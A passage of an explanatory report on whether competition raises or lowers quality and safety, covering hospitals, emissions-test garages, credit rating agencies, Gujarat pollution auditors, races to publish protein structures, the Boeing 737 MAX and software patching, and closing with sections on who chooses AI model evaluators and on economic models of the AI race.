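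The economists reply that when hospitals compete for patients who can choose, care also improves for those who can't. Gaynor and Town model a hospital with two kinds of patients. Some, such as those who need a new hip, choose the hospital where they expect the best results. Others, such as heart attack patients, arrive without having chosen. If the hospital gives everyone the same quality of care, it sets that quality to attract the first group, and the second group benefits too.

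Researchers also have a statistical reason to study patients who do not choose their hospital. When patients can choose, the most seriously ill may go to the best hospitals and raise the death rates there. This may have affected the results of *Heterogeneous effects of hospital competition on inpatient quality*, a 2024 study from China, which found more deaths from pneumonia and chronic lung disease where hospitals faced more competition. One explanation it offers is that very ill patients prefer large hospitals, which are mostly in crowded cities with many competing hospitals.

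Better management is one way the effort could spread through a hospital. In a 2015 paper, Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues scored the management of English hospitals and tested whether those with more rivals nearby scored higher. Hospitals might stay open because they are well managed, so the researchers used politics as an instrument for competition. Closing a hospital is unpopular, so governments avoid it where they might lose the next election, and those places have more hospitals as a result.

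In an early version of the study, one more nearby rival raised a hospital's management score by a third of a standard deviation and reduced heart attack deaths by 10.7 percent. That reduction looks too large for management alone to explain. Bloom and colleagues found that hospitals whose management score was one standard deviation higher had a death rate 0.66 percentage points lower. A third of that is 0.22 points, or less than 2 percent of the deaths in Cooper and colleagues' data. A simple correlation can understate the effect of management, because a single score measures management imperfectly, but the gap is wide enough to cast doubt on the 10.7 percent figure.

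In a 2016 study of Medicare patients, Carrie Colla and colleagues found little correlation between different measures of quality within the same hospital, so a hospital that was good at treating heart attacks was not necessarily good at replacing hips. Hospitals facing more competition had better results on some measures of heart attack care but essentially the same results for hip and knee replacements. The theory predicts the largest improvement for hip and knee patients, because they have the most freedom to choose a hospital.

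### Operations that lose money

Giuseppe Moscelli, Hugh Gravelle and Luigi Siciliani studied planned operations after the English reform. They found that the quality of hip and knee replacements fell and patients waited longer at public hospitals with more rivals, according to *The Impact of Hospital Competition on the Quality of Care in Europe*, a systematic review from 2024. The reform had no detectable effect on heart bypass surgery, which conflicts with Gaynor, Propper and Seiler's finding. But related studies confirmed that deaths from heart attacks and hip fractures fell at hospitals with more competitors.

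Moscelli and colleagues attribute this to hospitals losing more money on hip and knee replacements than on bypass surgery at the national prices. In the formula, competition lowers quality when the margin is negative. This can explain why hip replacements got worse, but it makes the fall in heart attack deaths harder to explain. If hospitals improved their general standard of care to attract planned patients, hip replacement patients should have benefited too. Hospitals may have competed for profitable patients and skimped on care for the rest, or something other than competition may have reduced heart attack deaths.

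Matthew Skellern also found in 2017 that competition tended to lower the quality of planned surgery in England. Skellern used patients' own reports of their health before and after an operation, which are a better measure of knee replacements than death rates because very few patients die from the operation. However, *Impact of patient choice and hospital competition on patient outcomes*, a 2022 study of rectal cancer surgery, cites earlier work which found that men who had prostate cancer surgery in competitive areas were less likely to need emergency readmission.

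A low price could also explain an American result that contradicts Kessler and McClellan's. Gautam Gowrisankaran and Robert Town (2003) studied heart attack and pneumonia patients in Los Angeles County and measured competition for Medicare and HMO patients separately. Mortality was higher where hospitals faced more competition for Medicare patients and lower where they faced more for HMO patients. They suggested that Medicare paid hospitals too little. According to *Competition and quality indicators in the health care sector*, they assumed that a hospital gives all its patients the same quality of care, so a hospital that depends on loss-making Medicare patients has a reason to lower quality for everyone.

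The explanation is plausible for pneumonia but less so for heart attacks. Gaynor and Town (the same Robert Town) point out that companies were opening hospitals devoted to heart disease, which they would have been unlikely to do if Medicare patients were unprofitable. Colla and colleagues offer clearer support. They found that dementia patients, on whom hospitals make little profit or lose money, received worse care where hospitals faced more competition, and suggested that hospitals may be discouraging these patients from coming.

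A regulator who wants competition to raise quality therefore has to set thousands of prices reasonably well. Too low a price for an operation can give hospitals a reason to neglect it, while too high a price can lead them to spend more on quality than it is worth to patients.

### When hospitals negotiate prices

England had earlier tried a different kind of competition, in which hospitals negotiated with the public bodies that bought care for local residents and could compete on price as well as quality. The government introduced this "internal market" in 1991, promoted competition until 1995, and discouraged it from 1997. Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage (2008) compared hospitals with and without competitors, both when the government encouraged competition and when it did not.

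They found that competition increased heart attack deaths. According to Gaynor and Town's account of an early version of the paper, the cumulative effect was about as large as the whole decline in heart attack deaths over the period, a decline probably due to better treatments. Hospitals may have moved resources into shortening waiting times, which buyers could easily observe, at the expense of care whose results buyers could not. The size of the effect is surprising because most experts believe that the internal market gave hospitals only weak financial incentives.

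An American reform produced a similar result. New Jersey stopped regulating hospital prices in 1992, while neighbouring New York kept its rules. Kevin Volpp and colleagues found that heart attack deaths in New Jersey's hospitals then rose relative to New York's. They had no data on prices, so they could not confirm that lower margins were the cause. In California, Dana Mukamel and colleagues found that non-profit hospitals facing more competition for insurers' contracts in the 1980s spent less on clinical care. They also found that hospitals with lower clinical spending had more deaths.

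Competition can still raise quality when prices are negotiable. The HMO patients in Los Angeles were less likely to die in more competitive parts of the county, although their insurers bargained over prices. Jose Escarce and colleagues studied six serious conditions, including stroke and hip fracture, and found that patients were less likely to die in less concentrated markets in California and New York, but not in Wisconsin. Insurers and patients may care more about quality in some places, or have better information about it. In theory, the effect of competition on quality depends on how strongly demand responds to price and to quality, but none of these studies measured those responses.

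Low profits may themselves make hospitals less safe, as they seem to do at small airlines. William Encinosa and Didem Bernard (2005) studied harm to patients, such as wound infections and surgical complications, at Florida hospitals between 1996 and 2000. Patients were more likely to be harmed at the quarter of hospitals with the lowest operating margins, all below −0.5 percent. Among the other three quarters, higher profits made no significant difference. If this threshold is real, price competition would endanger patients mainly where it pushes hospitals into loss. But Gaynor and Town doubt that the study's statistical method fully removed other differences between hospitals.

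### Mergers

The average concentration index of American hospital markets rose from 2,340 in 1987 to about 3,200 in 2006, mainly because hospitals merged. If competition saves lives, some of these mergers should have increased deaths. Studies of mergers have found little clear evidence of this.

Vivian Ho and Barton Hamilton examined 130 hospital mergers from the early 1990s and found no detectable change in deaths from heart attack or stroke, though some mergers led to more readmissions of heart patients and earlier discharge of newborns. Cory Capps studied mergers in New York and found 12 additional deaths per 1,000 patients with heart attacks or heart failure in the year after a merger, but the effect disappeared when Capps chose the comparison hospitals differently. A later study of 42 mergers in 16 states found mostly no effect, with a few improvements and a few declines.

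Nancy Beaulieu and colleagues (2020) studied a larger sample of 246 American hospitals that changed owners between 2009 and 2013. Patients rated their experience somewhat worse afterwards, by about the same as a drop from the 50th to the 41st percentile nationally. Deaths within 30 days and readmissions did not change significantly.

These results are weaker evidence against competition than they may seem, because many mergers do little to reduce it. The hospitals are far apart, or other rivals remain. Kessler and McClellan illustrated this with two mergers that American regulators challenged in 1994. In Port Huron, Michigan, the only two general hospitals wanted to combine, which would have pushed all ten of the nearest postal areas into the least competitive quarter of the country. Their model predicted more deaths and higher spending there. In Lee County, Florida, the merger would have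 changed concentration too little to matter for heart attack patients. A study that averaged the two would find a smaller effect than the one predicted for Port Huron.

A merger can also improve care by giving surgeons more practice. Gaynor and two colleagues estimated that if California had allowed heart bypass surgery only in hospitals that performed at least 200 a year, the death rate would have fallen from 2.5 to 2.05 percent, saving 118 lives. This benefit depends on the merger bringing operations together in one place. When the same team simulated a real merger in Oakland, the number of operations per hospital rose too little to save many lives. Patients lost more from higher prices than they gained from better surgery, leaving a net loss of $2.8 million to $4.4 million.

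Hospitals often argue that they need higher prices to pay for better care. Zack Cooper, Joseph Doyle, John Graves and Jonathan Gruber (2022) tested this with emergency patients, whose hospital depended partly on which ambulance company happened to pick them up. Patients taken to more expensive hospitals were less likely to die, but only in less concentrated markets. Elsewhere, the expensive hospitals had no detectable effect on survival, probably because a hospital with few rivals can charge a high price without providing better care.

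## Does competition make inspectors and raters more lenient?

Competition appears to have made garages more lenient when they test car emissions, and it may have done the same to credit rating agencies, though economists dispute the evidence on ratings. Studies of garages, rating agencies and pollution auditors suggest that inspectors often report what the customers paying them want to hear. A patient and a surgeon both want an operation to succeed, but the owner of an old car mainly wants a certificate, and the people who breathe the exhaust don't choose the garage. A garage can therefore serve its customer better by inspecting the car less strictly.

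### Emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private garages, petrol stations and car dealers to test vehicle emissions. It fixes the fee at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot compete for tests on price. The fee is small compared with what a regular customer spends on repairs. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) cites an estimate of over $2,200 a year for servicing and repairing one model of Jeep. Garages typically keep about half of such revenue as gross profit. Owners whose cars failed the test were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

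Bennett and colleagues studied 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. They measured competition by counting the other facilities within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. Facilities had an average of 1.6 such rivals. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Since about 7 percent of cars fail, this means that with one more rival, about one in 100 cars that would otherwise have failed passes.

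A higher pass rate could mean cleaner cars, so the researchers also looked at 442 facilities that test only their owner's vehicles, such as police cars or utility vans. These facilities have no customers to lose, so competition should not affect them. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. The estimates imply a fall of about 0.8 percentage points per garage, which suggests that fleets in areas with many garages differ from other fleets in some way the data do not capture.

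A change in the testing rules gives clearer evidence. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the memory of the car's computer, but this also resets several indicators that show whether the computer has finished checking the engine. Cars from model year 2000 or earlier can pass with two indicators unset, while newer cars can have only one. In a University of California study, the stricter limit halved the chance of passing a faulty car this way. An extra rival garage raised the pass rate of older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on newer ones. Older cars also fail more often, which gives garages more faults to overlook, but that alone would probably only reduce the effect for newer cars, not remove it.

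Competition also had no detectable effect on luxury cars' inspection results; their owners are less likely to switch garages. New garages responded to each rival about four times as strongly as established ones. They had few regular customers and could not attract more with a low introductory price. About three-quarters of them closed within two years.

The effect of one more rival is small compared with the total amount of cheating. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently pass 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should fail. However, a garage with no rival within two blocks may have several within a mile, so the study can't show how garages would behave if their customers had nowhere else to go.

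These findings are consistent with the evidence that competition between hospitals at fixed prices reduces deaths among heart attack patients. In both cases, firms that cannot compete on price offer more of what their customers value, which at a garage includes lenient inspections.

### Credit ratings after Fitch grew

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA down to D. Many pension funds and other investors are allowed to buy only bonds rated BBB− or better, known as investment grade, so a higher rating lets a company borrow more cheaply. Rating agencies originally charged the investors who read the ratings. In the early 1970s they began charging the companies that issue the bonds, around the time cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

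Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the bond-rating market until Fitch expanded in the late 1990s. In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–06, its average share rose from 17 to 42 percent in real estate but only from 12 to 15 percent in air, water, truck and pipeline transport. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used these differences to test how the two older agencies responded.

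Their ratings rose where Fitch gained market share. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), about one firm in five had a rating one notch higher, such as A instead of A−. After adjustment for each firm's finances, the figure was one in nine and only marginally statistically significant. The effect was larger for firms with a lot of debt, which have the most to gain from a good rating.

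The ratings also became worse at predicting which firms would default. Where Fitch's share was 13 percent, firms rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade firms, compared with only 2.2 times where its share was 31 percent. These ratios are imprecise because the data contain fewer than 200 defaults. But in industries where Fitch's share was higher, ratings were also less closely related to the interest rates that bond investors demanded.

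Becker and Milbourn tested whether Fitch had grown fastest in industries where defaults were hard to predict, which would produce the same pattern without any leniency. They predicted defaults from firms' accounts alone, and these predictions were no worse where Fitch was strong. Fitch also did not grow faster in industries where borrowing or profits were rising. Companies could not hide a bad rating, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated nearly all publicly issued American corporate bonds whether or not the issuer paid.

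*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) challenged this result. It controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. The effect of competition may also depend on who the new competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. It found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share, even though DBRS itself seems to have been relatively lenient.

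### Why reputation may not be enough

Rating agencies have long argued that inflating ratings would hurt their own business, because investors would stop trusting the ratings and companies would then have no reason to pay for them. A former Moody's executive said in 1995 that the company's track record was its "bread and butter".

Competition can weaken this restraint just as it can reduce a bank's charter value. A new rival reduces an agency's future profits, so the agency has less to lose if investors catch it inflating its ratings. Becker and Milbourn think this is the most likely explanation of their results.

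Reputation is also a weak restraint when mistakes take years to appear. Agencies give many corporate bonds their first rating ten or even twenty years before final repayment is due, and few borrowers default, so investors learn slowly whether a rating was too generous.

A company may leave a rating agency because the agency is strict. In other markets, the customers who leave are usually the ones harmed by bad work. The economist Johannes Hörner argued in 2002 that competition can give firms more reason to protect their reputations, because dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere, but his argument depends on that condition.

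Competition seems to help when the people who rely on the information also pay for it. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found in 2010 that it had good effects on stock analysts, whose income comes indirectly from the investors who use their research. Analysts also make short-term forecasts, so their errors show up quickly. But competition does not always make ratings worse when the rated firm pays. A 2008 study by Neil Doherty and two colleagues found that insurance company ratings became more informative when Standard & Poor's began to compete with A.M. Best. That change was from one agency to two, and competition may do harm only when it is stronger.

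### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

If inspectors are lenient because firms choose and pay them, they should report more honestly when firms no longer do. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in an experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. An auditor could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of anyone who filed a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were apparently inventing at least some of their readings.

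The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half continued to hire their own auditors. For the others, the researchers changed the system in several ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings.
- In the second year, they paid the more accurate auditors 52,500 rupees and the least accurate 35,000.

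To check how honest the ordinary audits were, the engineers also visited some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. The auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants were within the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, most of them only just. The engineers found that 59 percent were above it. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that the plant was within the limit.

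The new system reduced such false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with assigned auditors than at plants under the old system. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues consider those readings genuine because the same plants had broken the rules before.

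The experiment changed several parts of the audit system together, so it cannot show which change mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The effect of each change probably also depends on the others. For example, if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable to an auditor even with some rechecking. The experiment did not vary the number of auditors, so its evidence is about who hires an inspector and bears only indirectly on competition.

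### Does competition make people less moral?

Competition could also affect conduct more directly, by making people care less about harming others. In a 2013 experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech, people were more willing to give up money to save a mouse when they decided alone than when they traded in a market. Later experiments with different designs gave conflicting results.

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, tried to settle the question by asking many research teams to design their own experiments. They randomly assigned 18,123 people to the 45 online experiments, each comparing a competitive situation with a similar one without competition. Each team chose how to create competition and how to measure moral behaviour.

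On average, competition made behaviour worse by about 0.085 standard deviations, which is a small effect. If half the people in the group without competition fell below a certain standard of conduct, about 53 percent of the competitive group would.

The results varied much more between designs than chance would explain. The standard deviation of the true effects was between 0.17 and 0.19, about twice the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. Only four of the 45 experiments found a clear negative effect by the study's strict standard, and one found a clear positive effect. The average effect was also not significant in the half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly.

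These experiments give little support to the idea that competition makes people less moral in general. The results from New York and Gujarat can be explained without it, because a garage or an auditor can profit from leniency whatever its staff think of the practice. The theoretical model in *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) also suggests that a market with many small firms can avoid misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by serving a niche, or if the wrongdoing provokes an emotional reaction.

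### Who chooses the evaluators of AI models?

AI developers test their own models for dangerous capabilities and sometimes also hire outside evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, criticised the usual practice of letting companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves" at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Outside evaluators should be more independent, but the developer often decides how much they can do.

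The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes the practices of the forum's members, which are leading developers. It treats outside assessments as a supplement to internal ones. Developers "may engage" assessors at the times and in the depth they expect to be most informative, given the risk and the assessor's qualifications. This leaves developers free to choose their evaluators, as the plants in Gujarat once chose their auditors.

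AI evaluators therefore face some of the same pressures. Those that get some of their income from developers have a reason to avoid a reputation for being difficult, and more evaluators would give a developer more chances to find a lenient one. Evaluators also need access to models, which a developer can refuse next time. Because there are few frontier developers, losing one client may cost an evaluator far more than losing one car owner costs a garage. A comment on Buck's forum post *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron and, in the commenter's view, kept quiet because Enron was too big a client to lose.

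This evidence doesn't prove that AI evaluators write overly favourable reports. A favourable evaluation is also worth less to a developer than a pass is to a car owner if the developer can release the model without one. That would change if a government made a pass compulsory. The emissions test and the pollution audit were both compulsory, and those being inspected could still influence the result by choosing their inspector.

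A Gujarat-style system for AI would have an independent body assign the evaluators and pay them from a common fund, perhaps raised by a levy on developers. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a policy memo from the University of Oxford, proposes accrediting evaluators and having someone broker their relationships with AI companies. Those measures could help the independent body find qualified evaluators, but accreditation alone would probably not be enough, since Gujarat's auditors were lenient even when they risked losing their licences.

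Rechecking a test of an AI model would be harder than rechecking a chimney reading in Gujarat. Engineers who measure the same chimney a few days apart should get similar numbers, but two teams testing whether a model can help make a weapon may get different answers because one is better at drawing out what the model can do. A body that paid evaluators for accuracy would therefore need a second team at least as skilled as the first, with the same access to the model.

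## Does racing to be first lower safety?

The race that researchers have measured best is among biologists competing to publish first. Those who expect competition finish sooner and do worse work. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes suggest that hurrying to match a rival can also lead to deaths, though one case isn't enough to prove that competition was to blame. But software companies seem to fix security flaws faster when they have more rivals.

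### How a race differs from ordinary competition

A garage that spends an extra hour on an emissions test loses an hour's wages and perhaps a customer, but it can compete for that customer again next year. In a race, the reward depends on who finishes first, so time spent on checks costs money and also makes winning less likely.

Suppose two ferry companies are preparing to open the same new crossing. The first to open will earn $10 million from it and the second $2 million. One company is ready to sail but could spend another month testing its boat. The month would cost $50,000, and the test would save the company $400,000 on average by preventing accidents. It should run the test if

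benefit of the test > cost of the month + chance of being overtaken × (first prize − second prize)

| Situation | Chance of being overtaken | Difference between prizes | Total cost of waiting | Worth testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0% | None | $50,000 | Yes |
| Rival will open within 10 months | 10% | $8 million | $850,000 | No |
| Rival will open within 40 months | 2.5% | $8 million | $250,000 | Yes |
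| Rival within 10 months, prizes of $7 million and $5 million | 10% | $2 million | $250,000 | Yes |

The rival in the table is equally likely to open at any time in the period. The test would pay for itself eight times over if nobody else were trying to open the crossing, but a close rival and a large prize for opening first make it too expensive. An airline may postpone repairs because it cannot afford them, but even a rich company would have reason to skip this test, since most of the $850,000 comes from the risk of coming second.

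Secrecy can make a race to be first more harmful, because a company that cannot see its rival's progress cannot tell when it has time to spare. But the race would do much less harm if a regulator kept untested products off the market, because skipping tests would no longer help a company launch first.

Formal models of AI races are based on similar reasoning, and legal scholars have long had the same worry about patents. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, rewarding the first to file may lead inventors to rush less refined inventions to the patent office, but researchers have found it difficult to measure whether this happens.

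### Scientists racing to publish

*Race to the Bottom*, by the economists Hill and Stein (2025), measures the effect of racing to publish first in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They usually grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it, and adjust a model of the protein until it fits the data. Taking more time can improve both the crystal and the model, but it also gives another team a chance to publish first. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that losing teams received less attention but were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish.

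Their theory predicts that the most important projects will be the worst executed. Everyone can see which proteins matter, so those proteins attract the most teams, and each team hurries because it expects rivals.

Researchers can test this with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. It records the dates on which each team collected its X-ray data and submitted the finished structure. It also reports scores for how detailed the data are and how well the structure fits them. The archive calculates or checks these scores itself, so scientists cannot inflate them.

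To predict which proteins would attract rivals, Hill and Stein used only facts a scientist would know in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from and the number of earlier papers about it. From these they estimated how often other scientists would cite the structure. Their sample was 16,215 structures from ordinary laboratories, each the first published for its protein. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with proteins at the 10th.

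The popular proteins were more likely to be in a race, meaning that a second team had already submitted the same protein when the first team's structure became public. The difference was 3.8 percentage points, an increase of more than 60 percent from a baseline of about 6 percent. Teams finished the popular proteins about two and a half months sooner than the less popular ones, which took 1.8 years, and the quality of their structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. The time estimate is less reliable than the quality estimate because the archive does not record how long a team spent growing crystals.

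### Are popular proteins just harder?

Popular proteins might be harder to work on, or careless scientists might be more likely to choose them. Large proteins are generally harder than small ones, but adjusting for size reduced the estimated effect on quality by only about 10 percent. When Hill and Stein compared structures by the same lead scientist, a gap of about 0.5 standard deviations remained.

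Popular proteins might still be harder to work on in ways that size does not capture, so Hill and Stein also looked at structural-genomics consortia, which are publicly funded groups that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. The consortia publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures and care less about being first. If popular proteins are harder, the consortia's work on them should suffer too. The quality of that work fell by about 0.26 standard deviations between the 10th and 90th percentiles of popularity, compared with 0.65 in ordinary laboratories. The difference of about 0.4 is Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the effect of racing. The consortia also spent more time on popular proteins than on others, while ordinary laboratories spent less.

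This comparison assumes that popular proteins are harder to work on by the same amount in both groups. That is uncertain, because the consortia tend to work on smaller and less studied proteins. But if the consortia care at all about being first, the true effect of racing is larger than 0.4.

A survey experiment avoids the problem by changing only what scientists believe about their rivals. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, and told some of them at random that another team was almost certainly working on it. That group planned to finish in 11 months on average, compared with 17 months for those told they probably had no rival. They also planned slightly fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments, which lowered their score for care by 3.4 percent. The drop is small given how much sooner they planned to finish, possibly because scientists don't like to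 admit that they would skip checks. Only about one in ten of the biologists who received the survey completed it. In a wider survey of 8,237 scientists, competition shortened the planned time in every field.

### What the rushed structures cost

A rough structure may be enough to show what a protein does, but designing a drug usually takes a better one. By one common standard, about 35 percent of the ordinary laboratories' structures were not detailed enough for drug design. Later teams solved many of the proteins again, which closed about three-quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average.

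Improving a structure usually means starting again with a new crystal, which costs an estimated $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. The upper figure is probably too high, because it includes repeats that did not improve on the original. Some of the repeats that did improve on it might have happened without racing, as equipment got better.

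Structural biologists once limited the damage with an informal rule that when a team announced it had crystallised a protein, others usually left it to finish the work. Teams still raced to grow the crystal, where luck matters and several attempts are useful, but they did not have to race through the careful work that followed. The rule broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained. Some journals now promise to treat a paper that comes second like one that comes first, which makes the prizes more equal, as in the last row of the ferry table. Competition probably also makes scientists work harder, so Hill and Stein do not conclude that science needs less of it overall.

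### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with engines expected to be up to 15 percent more fuel-efficient. To compete with it, Boeing chose to put new engines on the 737, which dated from the 1960s, rather than design a new aircraft. An industry analyst estimated the cost at about $10 billion for a new design and $3 billion for new engines, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

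The new engines were larger and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It acted on a reading from a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. False readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

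Boeing's goal was for pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX without training in a flight simulator. It announced in 2014 that they could, two years before the FAA decided. An internal email from 2013 records a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, which would avoid stricter certification and more training. In 2017 Boeing's chief technical pilot wrote of simulator training, "Boeing will not allow that to happen."

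Managers also pressed staff to keep to the schedule. Rick Larsen, the Democratic congressman who chaired the aviation subcommittee, said in WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* that managers put countdown clocks in conference rooms. One engineer questioned MCAS's reliance on a single sensor. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds, but a company test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic".

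Boeing had plenty of money, unlike the struggling airlines whose accident rates seem to rise after bad financial years. It spent $43.1 billion buying back shares between 2013 and 2019, about six times the extra cost of a new design.

### What the inquiry blamed

The House committee's report, by its Democratic staff, identifies five themes. The first includes "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo, which the report says led to cost-cutting and a determination to stay on schedule. The others are wrong technical assumptions, concealment, conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf, and Boeing's influence over FAA managers. The report's summary of what caused the crashes lists the engineers' assumptions, the management's lack of openness and the FAA's poor oversight, but does not mention competition.

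It also describes how Boeing's priorities reportedly shifted from engineering to profit after the company merged with its rival McDonnell Douglas in 1997. If that account is right, a merger that reduced competition may have contributed to the problem. A draft internal FAA review in early 2019 found that Boeing had complied with the regulations, which suggests that the regulations were too weak.

AirlineRatings' *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?* disputes the finding about Airbus, calling it the report's most glaring error, and complains that the committee relied on general newspapers. The passage on Airbus does cite a New York Times article. The evidence on training is stronger because it comes from Boeing's own emails. They show that Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training, but they don't show that it would have behaved differently without Airbus.

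A detailed case like this can show how a commercial target influenced particular engineering decisions, but not how often this happens, because nobody investigates rushed aircraft that fly safely. It also cannot show what Boeing would have done without a rival. A monopolist might also have preferred to spend $3 billion instead of $10 billion, or might have kept selling the old 737 with its old engines. Airbus faced the same rivalry and also re-engined an existing aircraft, so neither the rivalry nor the re-engining explains why Boeing let one sensor control MCAS.

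### Software companies that patch faster

*Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) tests whether a software company releases a fix, or patch, for a security flaw sooner when its rivals have the same flaw. A single flaw often affects products from several companies, and the study compares flaws that affect different numbers of companies.

Companies patched security flaws faster when the flaws also affected their rivals, and they did the same when the flaws affected firms in other markets. The
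second effect suggests that competition for customers is not the only cause. Attackers can probably learn from the first patch where to look, which puts pressure on every company that has not yet fixed the flaw, whether or not it competes with the company that patched first.

A study of web browsers suggests the opposite. Browsers are free, so their makers compete on quality and earn money from advertising (Jo, 2024, *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*). An earlier version of the study, with data from 2007 to 2016, found that browser makers patched faster when the market was more concentrated, though the effect was weaker for a very dominant company. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because one measures competition by the number of companies that share a flaw and the other by market concentration.

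Patching speed is also only one part of security. A company might rush out a product full of flaws to beat its rivals and then fix each one promptly. Arora and colleagues' results cover only patching, so they cannot show whether competition led companies to release products with more flaws.

### When the defect comes to light

| | Protein structures | 737 MAX | Security patches |
|---|---|---|---|
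| What brings the reward | Publishing first | Winning airline orders | Fixing a known flaw quickly |
| Does the defect show before the reward? | Partly | No | Yes |
| Who suffers | Other scientists, and patients waiting for drugs | Passengers and crew | The software's users |
| Can the maker or others repair it later? | Yes, usually with a new experiment | The aircraft, but not the loss of life | Yes, the patch is the repair |

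Racing seems most dangerous when companies are rewarded before defects become apparent. Lion Air ordered 201 of Boeing's new MAX jets in November 2011, more than five years before the FAA certified the aircraft. The crashes eventually cost Boeing billions of dollars (Levin 2020, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*), but by then the MAX had become the best-selling jet in the company's history. Companies racing to patch a security flaw, by contrast, already know about the defect, and their speed protects users.

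Racing to be first can lower quality even when defects are easy to see. Since 2013 the Protein Data Bank has required an automatic quality report before a team submits a structure, so specialists can spot a poor one immediately. But a team with a poor structure can still get the credit if journals and other scientists give it to whoever finishes first.

Rushed work costs less to repair when others can build on it. Hill and Stein give the example of Charles Sibley, who published a survey of egg proteins from over 700 bird species in 1960. If Sibley had rushed and covered only half of them, someone else could have added the rest without repeating anything. Repairing a rushed protein structure usually means starting again from a new crystal, which wastes money but rarely puts anyone in immediate danger.

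A flaw in an aircraft already in service has to be fixed before it causes another accident. In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months later, before the software was ready.

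## What do economic models of the AI race predict?

Most economic models of the AI race predict that rival developers will move faster, and run a greater risk of disaster, than they would if they could decide together. In some models, rivals hold back under certain conditions even without an agreement. All of these results depend on the models' assumptions, and the probabilities of catastrophe depend heavily on numbers that the modelers chose.

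### Trading safety for speed

Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Teams differ in their enmity, which is how much they mind losing. Enmity ranges from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (the team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster).

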